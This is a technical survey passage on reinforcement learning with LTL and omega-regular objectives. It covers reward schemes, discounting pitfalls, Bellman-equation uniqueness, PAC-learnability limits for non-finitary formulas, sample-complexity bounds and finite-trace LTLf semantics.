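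Early reward schemes had this flaw. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* lists among them a 2019 method by Hasanbeig and colleagues that combined a constant reward for accepting states with a constant discount. The 2014 method of Sadigh and colleagues has the same flaw and a second one. It chooses one pair from a Rabin automaton, rewards the transitions that must occur infinitely often, and penalises those that may occur only finitely often. They claimed that, with suitable settings, this finds a policy that satisfies the formula with probability one whenever such a policy exists.

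*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* refutes this claim with a robot on a square of four cells. The robot starts in one corner, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The other two corners carry the labels g0 and g1. The robot can rest, or it can go, which takes it to the neighbouring cell in its row or the one in its column, each with probability 1/2. The formula is

(F G g0 ∨ F G g1) ∧ G ¬b

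where b marks the forbidden cell. A robot that goes once and then rests forever is certain to satisfy it. But the Rabin automaton has a separate pair for each of the two good cells, and the reward for one pair pays only in that pair's cell. A robot that earns rewards in g0 and lands in g1 therefore sets off again, and half the time it enters the forbidden cell. Its overall probability of success is 2/3, and the reward for the other pair does no better. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton avoids this particular problem because it has a single acceptance condition, but it still needs a reward that doesn't favour frequent visits.

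### Rewards that ignore frequency

The remedy in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* is to end the run at random. After each accepting transition, the run stops with probability 1 − ζ and pays a reward of 1, where ζ is a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it continues as before. There is no discounting and no other reward. If a trajectory would contain N accepting transitions in total, the agent gets the reward with probability

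1 − ζ^N

This is 1 if N is infinite and 0 if N is zero, however long the agent takes between visits. Policy A therefore scores 1 and policy B scores 0.5 for every ζ.

Voloshin and colleagues get the same ranking from a method that they call eventual discounting. The agent receives a reward of 1 at every accepting state, and the discount γ applies only at those states. All other steps leave the value of future rewards unchanged. A trajectory with N accepting visits earns

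1 + γ + … + γ^(N−1) = (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ)

This expression multiplied by 1 − γ equals the previous one with γ in place of ζ. But the agent receives a single reward at a random time under one scheme and a reward at every visit under the other.

Rewards of either kind can be rare, and Voloshin and colleagues make this less of a problem by reusing experience. The agent knows the whole automaton, so after one real step it can work out which automaton state would have come next from each possible starting state. If the robot moves from the aisle to the shelf, it can update its estimates for both "already been to the dock" and "not yet been to the dock", although only one was true.

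The third scheme discounts everywhere, but at two different rates. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set

- reward 1 − γB and discount γB at accepting states
- reward 0 and discount γ at all other states

with γB < γ < 1. If γ were exactly 1, a trajectory with N visits would earn 1 − γB^N, as in the other two schemes. With γ slightly below 1, a long wait between visits costs something.

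Policy A spends nine steps in other states between visits, so its value v at an accepting state satisfies v = 1 − γB + γB γ⁹ v. Its value at the start is γ¹⁰ v, because it needs ten steps to reach the first accepting state. Policy B's value is 0.5 γ. For γB = 0.99, they are:

| γ | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.095 | 0.495 |
| 0.999 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 0.9999 | 0.917 | 0.500 |
| 0.99999 | 0.991 | 0.500 |

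In the first row the two discounts are equal, so the scheme is the ordinary discounted reward multiplied by 0.01, and B has the higher value. From the second row on, A has the higher value, and that value approaches A's satisfaction probability.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that every policy's value approaches its satisfaction probability if γ and γB both approach 1 and

(1 − γ) / (1 − γB) → 0

so 1 − γ has to shrink faster than 1 − γB. The reason is visible in their lower bound for the value of an accepting state to which the policy keeps returning:

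1 / (1 + n (1 − γ)/(1 − γB) − n (1 − γ))

Here n is the average number of steps between visits. The settings in the third row of the table are far too low for a policy that returns only once every 10,000 steps. Such a policy is certain to satisfy the formula but scores about 0.006, less than B.

The discount γB has to approach 1 for a different reason. Suppose a policy makes 100 accepting visits and then no more. It violates the formula, but with γB = 0.99 it can earn 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, which is more than B earns. With γB = 0.9999 it earns only 0.01. One way to meet both requirements is to set 1 − γB to the square root of 1 − γ, as with γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999.

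Bozkurt and colleagues tried the scheme on two small grids with γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. The robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. In the first task, it has to settle in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one. The shortest route has a 0.2 risk of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 episodes the robot had learned a detour that succeeds with probability one. In the second task, it goes back and forth between a baby and a charger, avoids a danger zone, and notifies an adult if the baby wakes up. The automaton for this formula has 47 states and the product has 940. When the automaton requires a jump, the agent learns when to make it by trial and error. A wrong jump spoils the current episode, but the agent can choose differently in the next.

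### How close to 1 is close enough?

In a finite environment, each scheme ranks a best policy first once its parameters are close enough to 1. How close depends on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

The robot with two routes to a charger shows the difficulty. Route 1 succeeds with probability 0.9. Route 2 reaches its charger with probability 0.99, but the 0.001 risk on every circuit makes its satisfaction probability zero. If the run ends with probability 1 − ζ at each accepting transition, route 1 scores 0.9 for every ζ, while route 2 scores

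0.99 (1 − ζ) / (1 − 0.999 ζ)

| ζ | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.981 |
| 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.901 |
| 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.495 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.090 |

Route 1 is better when ζ is above 0.9901. If the risk per circuit were 0.0001, the threshold would be 0.9990, and if the risk were zero, route 2 would be better for every ζ. An agent that has completed a few hundred circuits without falling can't tell these cases apart with any confidence.

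The proofs show which quantities matter. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, a value of ζ is high enough if (1 − ζ) f < δ. Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions that any policy makes before its trajectory settles into the states where it will stay, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best. On the two routes f is 990 and δ is 0.9, so any ζ above 0.9991 is safe. Voloshin and colleagues bound the loss instead. The policy that is best under eventual discounting falls short of the highest satisfaction probability by at most

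2m ln(1/γ)

where m is the largest expected number of accepting visits, over all policies, on trajectories that violate the formula. Here m is also 990, so the bound is 0.20 for γ = 0.9999 and 0.02 for γ = 0.99999. The bound is a real advance on a bare statement about limits, because it says how quickly the error shrinks. But nobody can evaluate it without knowing m.

If there are infinitely many policies, as with continuous actions, m can be infinite. Then, however large a number we pick, some policy completes the task at least that many times before failing. Voloshin and colleagues say that nobody could distinguish such policies from the best ones until the heat death of the universe. They point out that computers have finite precision and so can represent only finitely many policies. This makes m finite, but it can still be large.

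If some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, any ζ is high enough in theory, because only such a policy scores exactly 1. In practice the differences can be too small to detect. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tests this with two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends where there are none. The second has none along the way but ends in an accepting end component. If the first chain has 20 accepting transitions, for example, wrongly choosing it scores 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, while choosing the second scores 1. With 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, Q-learning at low values of ζ rated the two choices as equal, and the resulting policy chose between them with equal probability and satisfied the formula half the time. At higher values it chose the second chain, but its estimate for the first fell to the true value of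 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* notes that algorithms for discounted rewards converge slowly and can become unstable as the discount factor approaches 1.

### False solutions without discounting

Several later papers, including one by Voloshin and colleagues, set γ to exactly 1 between accepting visits, which removes the penalty for slow returns. But then the Bellman equations that the agent is trying to solve can have more than one solution. These equations state that the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

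*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* gives an example with three states. From the first, one action leads to an accepting state and another leads to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. With the rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues and γ = 1, the equations for these two states are

V(accepting) = 1 − γB + γB V(accepting)

V(non-accepting) = V(non-accepting)

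The first equation has only the solution 1, while any number solves the second. The true value for the second is 0, but a learner that has settled on 2 will choose the wrong action and never correct its estimate, because 2 also satisfies the equation.

The starting estimates therefore matter. Bozkurt and colleagues note that if every estimate starts at 1, undiscounted Q-learning can't lower any of them. Starting at 0 solves the three-state example but not every case. Suppose a robot can either wait where it is or take a route that succeeds with probability 0.9. A few lucky trips raise its estimate for the route to 0.95. Waiting leads back to the same state, so the estimate for waiting can rise to 0.95 too. Later trips bring the estimate for the route down to 0.9. The estimate for waiting stays at 0.95 because the robot now updates it only from itself, so the robot prefers to wait forever.

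*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* proves that, for a fixed policy, the true value is the only solution to the Bellman equation if γ < 1. If γ = 1, it is the only solution that assigns 0 to every state in a rejecting component, a set of states that the policy never leaves and that contains no accepting state. An agent that knew the possible transitions could identify those states and fix their values at 0, but a model-free agent doesn't have this information.

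Even correct values don't always determine a good policy. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a product with a single state and two actions, only one of which is accepting. Both actions have value 1, because the agent can still choose the accepting action after taking the other one. An agent that picks either action based on these values may therefore choose the wrong one forever. The Mungojerrie tool avoids this by choosing at random among the actions with the highest value. A discount factor γ slightly below 1 also avoids it, because every wasted step then lowers the value, which breaks the tie. This makes the solution unique, but it brings back the question of how close to 1 γ has to be.

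### Why no discounted translation works everywhere

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that this dependence on the environment extends beyond the known schemes. It considers translations that turn a formula into a reward using the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities. A translation preserves optimality if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that is best under the reward is also best for the formula. The paper proves that no translation into discounted rewards preserves optimality even for "F exit", and that the same is true for safety formulas.

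In the proof, an agent can take a direct route to the exit or enter a waiting room. At first, the direct route always works and nobody ever leaves the waiting room, so under any suitable reward function the direct route must have a higher expected discounted reward, by some margin. The proof then changes the probabilities so that the direct route occasionally fails, while an agent in the waiting room has a tiny chance of getting out at each step. The waiting room is now the better option, because everyone who enters it eventually reaches the exit. But if the wait is long enough, discounting makes any reward after it negligible, and the direct route still has the higher expected discounted reward.

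For instance, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the exit, a direct route that succeeds with probability 0.9 has an expected discounted return of about 0.9. A waiting room that releases the agent with probability 0.001 per step has an expected discounted return of about 0.09, although it satisfies the objective with probability 1. The argument doesn't rely on reward machines having finite memory, so it also rules out discounted rewards that depend on the entire history.

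One way round the theorem is to change the environment as well as the reward, as building the product does, provided that the agent can still simulate the new environment without knowing the probabilities. Alur and colleagues show that, for reachability and safety, no such reduction to discounted rewards is robust, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the reward may not be nearly optimal for the formula. This matters because a learning agent usually finds only a nearly optimal policy.

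Limit-average rewards work better. For "F exit", a reward machine with two states is enough. It gives a reward of 0 per step until the agent reaches the exit and 1 per step from then on. The long-run average is 1 if the agent ever reaches the exit and 0 otherwise, so its expected value equals the probability of satisfying the objective. Swapping the two rewards gives a machine for the safety objective of never reaching the exit.

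For "G F dock", however, Alur and colleagues prove that no limit-average reward machine works in all environments if it reads only the labels. Such a machine must give a higher average reward per step, by some fixed margin, for always being at the dock than for never being there. If the robot keeps returning to the dock, but with very long gaps, its average reward is almost the same as if it never visited. A policy that stays at the dock forever with probability 0.99 and otherwise never visits it therefore scores higher than one that is certain to keep returning after long gaps. The paper left open whether a machine designed for the particular states and actions could do better.

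### Average rewards with enough memory

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that such machines exist for every LTL formula and every omega-regular objective. They first show that some memory is necessary, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that succeeds ends up driving forever on the same stretch of road as a car that never visits the station. If rewards depend only on the latest transition, both cars receive the same long-run average reward, so a policy that never visits the station is optimal whenever a successful one is.

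Their machine rewards the agent for keeping to prescribed actions rather than for each accepting visit. A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, can find the accepting end components of the product and, within them, smaller ones with just one action per state. An agent that follows these actions stays inside the component and visits accepting states infinitely often. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step in such a component as long as the agent takes the prescribed action. After one deviation, it gives 0 forever.

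The prescribed actions are necessary because a learner can stay in an accepting end component forever without meeting the acceptance condition. Suppose a robot in such a component can either shuttle between dock and shelf or wait at the dock. If every step in the component were rewarded, a robot that waited forever would receive as much reward as one that kept visiting the shelf.

Under this reward, once policy A has reached its component, it earns 1 on each of its ten steps per round. Its long-run average reward is 1 and B's is 0.5, the same as their satisfaction probabilities.

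If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records every product transition that has occurred and searches this partial record for components. If the agent deviates from a prescribed action, the reward stops, but it can resume once the agent discovers a new transition. With probability one, the agent eventually sees every possible result of the actions it keeps repeating, so the part of the record it uses becomes correct. The translation is also robust, meaning that a policy within ε of the best average reward is within ε of the highest satisfaction probability.

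The drawback is the size of the machine, which needs a different state for each set of recorded transitions. The warehouse has four states and three actions, so with a two-state automaton there are 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 conceivable product transitions and up to 2¹⁹² (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) sets of them. An agent would encounter only a tiny fraction of these sets, but the result is more useful as a proof of what is possible than as a practical method. When the possible transitions are known, the machine is about as small as the automaton.

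Le and colleagues also give an algorithm for maximising the average reward. In round k, it calls an existing method for discounted rewards with three settings:

- a discount of 1 − 1/k
- an allowed error of 1/k
- an allowed probability of failure of 1/k²

The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability one only finitely many rounds fail. From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal, though the proof puts no bound on when that round comes. Together with the reward machine, this result proves that an agent can learn an optimal policy for any LTL formula in the limit, without knowing how high a discount the environment requires.

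### Learning without restarts

Most of these methods repeatedly reset the agent to its starting state during training, so a robot that has fallen into a pit or made a wrong jump in the automaton gets another attempt. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* develops a model-free method for an agent that learns over a single lifetime without resets.

This requires restrictions on both the environment and the formula. The environment must be communicating, meaning the agent can reach every state from every other state under some policy. The paper also covers a somewhat wider class of environments. The formula must be an absolute liveness property, one that stays true when we add any finite sequence of events to the start of the trajectory. G F dock and F G dock qualify, but G ¬hazard doesn't, because a single early slide into the hazard makes it permanently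 false. In a communicating environment, the highest probability of satisfying such a formula is either 0 or 1.

Average rewards are much safer under these conditions. Policy B beat policy A because the agent could gamble on a trap it could not leave. If the whole product is communicating, there is no such trap, so the highest possible average reward is available from every state. If that reward is positive, a policy that earns it from every state keeps making accepting transitions with probability one.

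The product can fail to be communicating even if the environment is, since the automaton may enter a state from which it can't return. The method therefore changes the specification and builds a reward machine that always allows a return. Its learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, estimates long-run averages instead of discounted sums. In the paper's experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies without restarts, including on tasks where earlier methods failed because their product was not communicating. Its training time was also competitive on tasks with restarts. A designer can also have the agent maximise an ordinary average reward, as a second objective, among the policies that satisfy the formula.

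If some trajectory satisfies a formula φ, then F φ is an absolute liveness property. Adding the F can change the requirement considerably. For example, G ¬hazard becomes F G ¬hazard, which lets the robot slide onto the wet patch any finite number of times.

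## How much experience does learning an LTL objective take?

An agent that is certain to find the best policy eventually can still have a bad one after a billion steps. To stop training and use the result, one needs a guarantee that holds after a definite number of samples. The standard one is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The user picks an error ε and a failure probability δ. After a bounded number of samples, the learned policy's probability of satisfying the objective must be within ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if ε and δ are both 0.1 and the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, each training run must have at least a 0.9 chance of producing a policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 or more.

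The bound on the number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, which the user knows, but not on the transition probabilities, which the agent is supposed to learn. Algorithms with such a guarantee exist for discounted rewards. Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can guarantee a polynomial bound of this kind for an LTL formula in every environment if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. None of the common patterns in Spot's guide is finitary.

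### Two environments that mirror each other

The proof centers on two environments with three states each. The agent starts in g and has two actions, a1 and a2. In the first environment, a1 leads to the goal h with probability p, and a2 leads to a trap q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. It can never leave h or q. The second environment is the same except that a1 leads to the trap and a2 to the goal. In both, always choosing the action that can lead to h satisfies the formula F h with probability one, however small p is.

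No policy can be within ε of the best in both environments if ε is below 1/2. Either action leads out of g with probability p, so the agent's choices affect only where it goes, not when it leaves. The action that takes it to h in one environment takes it to q in the other, so a policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1. Being within ε of the best in both would require both probabilities to exceed 1/2, which is impossible.

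Now suppose a learner has taken N samples and none of them led out of g. The data look the same in both environments, so the learner has no basis for choosing between a1 and a2, and in at least one environment it fails with probability at least 1/2. The probability that none of N samples leads out of g is at least (1 − p)^N. In the worse environment, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. For this to be at most δ, we need

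N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

| p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 | Least failure probability after 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 | practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 0.00002 |
| 0.0001 | 16,094 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | 0.495 |

The error ε doesn't appear in the bound, so accepting a policy within 0.4 of the best instead of 0.1 doesn't lower it. The numbers of states and actions are the same in every row, so any bound that uses only ε, δ and these two numbers gives the same N for every p, and that N is insufficient when p is small enough. The proof holds even when the learner can sample any action in any state, as in a simulator, so the obstacle isn't the difficulty of exploring.

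### From one formula to all non-finitary formulas

The same environments work for other formulas if we change the labels. For G ¬hazard, q is the hazard and g and h are ordinary floor. For G F dock, g and h are labeled "dock" and q is labeled "lab". In both cases, a trajectory that ends in h satisfies the formula and one that ends in q violates it, so the agent faces the same problem as before.

To show that suitable labels always exist, Yang and colleagues define uncommittable words. Each is a sequence of labels with a beginning followed by a cycle that repeats forever. An uncommittable accepting word satisfies the formula, but some alternative ending would violate it after any number of repetitions. For G F dock, "dock, dock, dock, …" is such a word, because the robot can always go to the lab and stay there. An uncommittable rejecting word violates the formula, but some alternative ending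 would satisfy it after any number of repetitions. The same dock sequence is an example for F lab, because a visit to the lab after any number of steps would satisfy that formula.

Every formula outside the guarantee class has an uncommittable accepting word. Take a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula, and suppose that no path leads from a reachable accepting cycle to a rejecting one. The formula would then be certain to come true once the automaton reached an accepting cycle, so a finite prefix would always prove it, and it would be a guarantee formula. For any other formula, such a path exists, and the labels along the cycle and the path give the word. By a symmetrical argument, every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable rejecting word. Only finitary formulas belong to both classes, so every non-finitary formula has at least one of the two kinds of word.

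The rest of the proof replaces each of the three states with a chain of states that carry the right labels. While the agent waits, it repeats the cycle. One exit continues the cycle forever and the other leads to the alternative ending, and whichever makes the formula true corresponds to h. The same bound on N holds. Alur and colleagues published a related theorem at about the same time, but their proof gives a single safety objective that no algorithm can learn in this sense, whereas the theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to each non-finitary formula.

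Rare events do much less damage to finitary formulas. Suppose the formula requires the agent to reach h within 100 steps, and p is one in a million. Even the best policy then succeeds with a probability of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong action costs almost nothing. For the general case, Yang and colleagues run the formula's automaton alongside the environment, give a reward of 1 when it accepts, and apply a known algorithm for rewards with a fixed horizon H. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples grows as

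|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε

where |S| is the number of product states and |A| the number of actions. The automaton can be very large, but its size is a constant once the formula is fixed.

### Fifteen algorithms on the counterexample

Yang and colleagues also measured how many samples existing algorithms need. They combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards, including those of Sadigh, Bozkurt, Hahn and their colleagues, with Q-learning and two related learning algorithms. They ran all 15 combinations on F h in the three-state environment, with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 values of N from 10 to 100,000. They repeated the training many times for each setting to estimate how often the learned policy was within 0.1 of the best.

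For each p, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increased. The algorithms needed more samples to reach a success rate of 0.9 as p decreased. Results were similar in a grid world where each move failed with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9.

The paper describes the growth as exponential. In the experiment, p fell by a constant factor at each step. The proven bound is exponential in the number of decimal places of p but only roughly proportional to 1/p, rising from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001.

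The theorem doesn't depend on this experiment, and the first environment was built to be difficult. But the results show that popular algorithms already exhibit the effect at ordinary probabilities such as one in a thousand. Someone training an agent in a new environment doesn't know p, so they can't tell where their N falls on the curve.

### What the user would have to know

A guarantee becomes possible if the user can supply another fact about the environment. The simplest such fact is a lower bound on the smallest non-zero transition probability. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi credit this approach to Brázdil and colleagues (2014), who developed it for formulas such as F h and described how to extend it to LTL.

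The limit lets the agent conclude that a transition it hasn't seen doesn't exist. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues give the calculation in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026). If an action had another outcome, that outcome would have probability at least p_min, so the chance that n samples all miss it would be at most (1 − p_min)^n. With p_min = 0.001, the agent needs 4,603 samples of an action to reduce this risk to 1%.

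For a board game or a simulator, a user can read p_min off the rules or the code. For a physical robot, they would have to put a lower limit on the probability of every event that can happen, including faults nobody has thought of. Setting the limit too high makes the guarantee false. Suppose the user enters 0.01 and the true probability of leaving g is 0.0001. In about nine runs out of ten, the agent sees no exit in 459 samples of each action and wrongly concludes that it can never leave g.

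Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) set a weaker requirement for the algorithm. According to Yang and colleagues, their method runs for a set time and then returns a policy with whatever error bound it has reached. The method covers guarantee formulas. It estimates each transition probability, subtracts a safety margin, and assigns the leftover probability to the worst outcome for a lower bound and to the best outcome for an upper bound. Suppose the warehouse robot has moved out from the aisle 100 times and reached the shelf 90 times. With an allowed error of 0.1 per estimate, the margin is 0.12, and the probability of reaching the shelf lies between 0.78 and 1. After 9,000 successes in 10,000 attempts, the interval is 0.888 to 0.912. If the agent has learned nothing useful, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which is uninformative but not misleading. But Perez and colleagues note that this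 method also uses the minimum transition probability, so a wrong value for it can make the interval wrong.

Other methods need to know how long the environment takes to reach a steady state. Yang and colleagues say that Fu and Topcu's guarantee depends on this time, and Perez and colleagues add that the algorithm must know which transitions are possible. In the mirror-image environments, knowing the possible transitions would be enough to identify the right action. It would not be enough if each action could lead to either h or q, with one action reaching h nine times as often as q and the other reaching q nine times as often as h. The possible transitions would then be the same in both environments, and the agent would again have to wait for exits from g.

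Perez and colleagues use a single number, the ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed policy, T is the smallest number of steps in which the agent has at least a 1 − ε probability of entering a set of states that it will never leave and visiting every state in that set twice. For an environment, T is the largest such value over all deterministic stationary policies. In the three-state environment with ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 for p = 0.001 and about 3 million for p = 0.000001, so knowing T gives the learner information about p that it lacks in the impossibility proof.

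Their algorithm treats every action it hasn't sampled enough as if it led straight to success. The best policy under this assumption leads the agent to those actions, so the agent needs no separate exploration rule. The algorithm runs this policy for T steps, updates its estimates, and repeats until the policy can reach only well-sampled actions within T steps. The number of steps on which the policy is poor grows at most as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors.

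This bound is polynomial but can be very large. In one of their tests, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair and guarantees only that the policy is within 6ε, or 0.3, of the best. A robot taking one step per second would need more than two years for each pair. In simulation, training took about 40 minutes and every observed policy was optimal, so the required number is probably much higher than necessary.

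A user who doesn't know T can calculate an upper limit for it from p_min, the smallest probability, but the limit is loose. For the same grid, where p_min is 0.2, the limit is about 22 billion steps, while T is 19. An engineer who has watched a system for years may have a better idea of T, but T depends on the slowest policy, which may be one that nobody has tried.

More recent work has determined almost exactly how much experience one important case requires. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study requirements to visit some set of states infinitely often, the form that LTL objectives take in the product. Their learner can sample any action in any state. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

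1/p + B/ε²

samples per state-action pair, and no algorithm can do substantially better. Here B limits the average time before the agent settles into states that it will keep revisiting. The number p is now a lower limit on the probabilities of transitions inside the sets of states where an agent can stay forever. An earlier bound by Voloshin and colleagues (2022) had |S|²B/ε⁴ as its second term. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, the new term is smaller by a factor of a million.

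The two terms correspond to two tasks. The agent has to find out where it can stay forever, which takes about 1/p samples, and estimate its chances of getting there, which takes about B/ε². For plain reachability, the second term is enough. This is consistent with the mirror-image example, because leaving g takes 1/p steps on average, so B is also about 1/p.

Wagner and colleagues show that the first term is necessary with an example in which the agent settles within two steps whatever it does. One action gives it a 1/2 chance of revisiting a target forever. The other leads to a place from which it returns to the target with probability β at each step. This second action is worthless if β is zero, but certain to succeed if β is one in a million, because the agent then returns infinitely often. Telling these cases apart takes on the order of a million samples, even though B is 2. They concede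 that suitable values for p and B may not be available in practice.

### Guessing the missing number

If p_min is unknown, the agent can guess it and keep lowering the guess. In stage k, the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues sets its guess, the error ε and the failure probability δ to 1/2^k, and takes as many samples as these settings require. Eventually the guess falls below the true p_min, and from then on every stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Later still, ε falls below the gap between the best deterministic stationary policy and the next best, so a policy within ε of the best must be the best. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, as in the algorithm of Le and colleagues, so with probability one every policy after some stage is optimal.

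The agent can't tell when it has reached that stage. For the warehouse robot that must reach the shelf without touching the wet patch, p_min is 0.1 and the gap between the two best values is 0.9, so the guarantee of optimality begins at stage 4. Someone who knew only the numbers of states and actions and that all probabilities were multiples of 0.1 would have to use the paper's general lower bound for the gap, about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, and could guarantee optimality only from stage 112.

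Palasamudram and colleagues tested a practical version on nine standard benchmarks, with ten runs each. In the median case, the policies stopped improving at stage 2. On one benchmark, the upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability only began to converge around stage 16, so the agent had the right policy long before the bounds could have confirmed it. At least one benchmark is a weak test, because the highest possible satisfaction probability is 0 and every policy is therefore optimal.

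*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) aims for a weaker guarantee. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best one over all training episodes. An algorithm is regret-free if the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. An agent can meet this standard and still never stop making mistakes, for example by using a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the best policy in all others. That may be acceptable for a system that keeps learning while it works, but not for someone who wants to stop training and deploy the latest policy.

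### Objectives that are continuous over trajectories

Instead of assuming more knowledge of the environment, one can change the objective. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a general condition under which this works. An objective assigns a score to each trajectory. It is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. A discounted sum of rewards meets this condition. For example, with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the sums for two trajectories that agree for 66 steps differ by less than 0.01. An LTL formula gives only scores of 0 and 1, so for any ε below 1 the first H steps must determine the score. The LTL formulas that meet the condition are therefore exactly the finitary ones.

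This condition concerns trajectories, whereas the jump in the value of G ¬sA from 1 to 0 was a failure of continuity over policies. An objective can be continuous over policies and still be discontinuous over trajectories. In the first of the mirror-image environments, a stationary policy that chooses a1 with probability x satisfies F h with probability x, so small changes in the policy make only small changes in its value. Yet no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for F h. The formula is discontinuous over trajectories, because an agent that has waited in g for any number of steps may still reach h or q.

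To prove that continuity is enough, the 2023 paper replaces the objective with one that depends only on the first H steps. If the replacement never differs from the original by more than ε, a policy within ε of the best for the replacement is within 3ε of the best for the original. The agent can then treat each possible history of up to H steps as a separate state and use a known algorithm for a fixed horizon. For the warehouse robot and H = 66, there would be about 10⁷¹ histories. This definition of PAC-learnable allows that, since it requires only that the number of samples have a finite bound, which need not be polynomial.

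The paper's other condition is that the objective is computable, meaning that a program can read a trajectory and calculate its score to any chosen accuracy. The program must give each answer after reading finitely many steps, so a computable objective is also continuous, and the agent can calculate H instead of being given it. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Discounted reward machines meet these conditions, and so does the reward scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues for any fixed pair of discounts below 1. An agent can therefore have a PAC guarantee for the reward without one for the formula. In the three-state environment with p = 0.000001, γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the best policy's expected discounted reward is only about 0.09. A learner whose guarantee allows an error of up to 0.1 in the reward may therefore return the policy that always ends in the trap.

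## What changes when satisfaction is finite, discounted or graded?

An LTL formula applies to an infinite trajectory, gives late events as much weight as early ones, and is either true or false. Researchers have designed objectives that drop one or more of these features. These objectives are often easier to learn, but they can rank policies differently than the original formula does.

### Formulas on finite traces

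Training episodes end, so one option is to evaluate a formula on the finite sequence of labels that an episode produces, called a finite trace. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, studied this variant, LTLf. Its formulas look the same as in LTL, but their truth conditions stop at the last step, n:

- X φ is true at step t if t < n and φ is true at t + 1.
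- φ U ψ is true at t if ψ is true at some step from t to n, and φ is true at every step before that.

On a finite trace, F φ means that φ is true at some step from the current one to the last, and G φ means that φ is true at every such step. At the last step, both mean the same as φ, and X φ is false whatever φ is. *LTLf satisfiability checking* (2014) also uses a "weak next" operator, which is always true at the last step and otherwise works like X.

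The courier that alternates between the dock and the lab shows how much can depend on when the episode stops:

| Formula | Never stops | Stops after dock, lab, dock, lab | Stops after dock, lab, dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬hazard | true | true | true |
| G(dock → X lab) | true | true | false |
| The same with weak next | true | true | true |
| G F dock | true | false | true |
| F G lab | false | true | false |

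De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on finite traces, G F φ and F G φ both reduce to "φ is true at the last step". The warehouse requirement G F shelf ∧ G F dock therefore becomes impossible to satisfy, because the robot would have to be in both places when the episode ends. Requirements that link two events keep more of their meaning. G(call → F dock) still requires the robot to visit the dock at or after every call, by the end of the episode.

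An ordinary finite automaton can check any LTLf formula. It reads the trace and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. For F G dock, it needs two states, "at the dock" and "elsewhere", and accepts if it ends in the first. On infinite trajectories, the same formula has no deterministic Büchi automaton.

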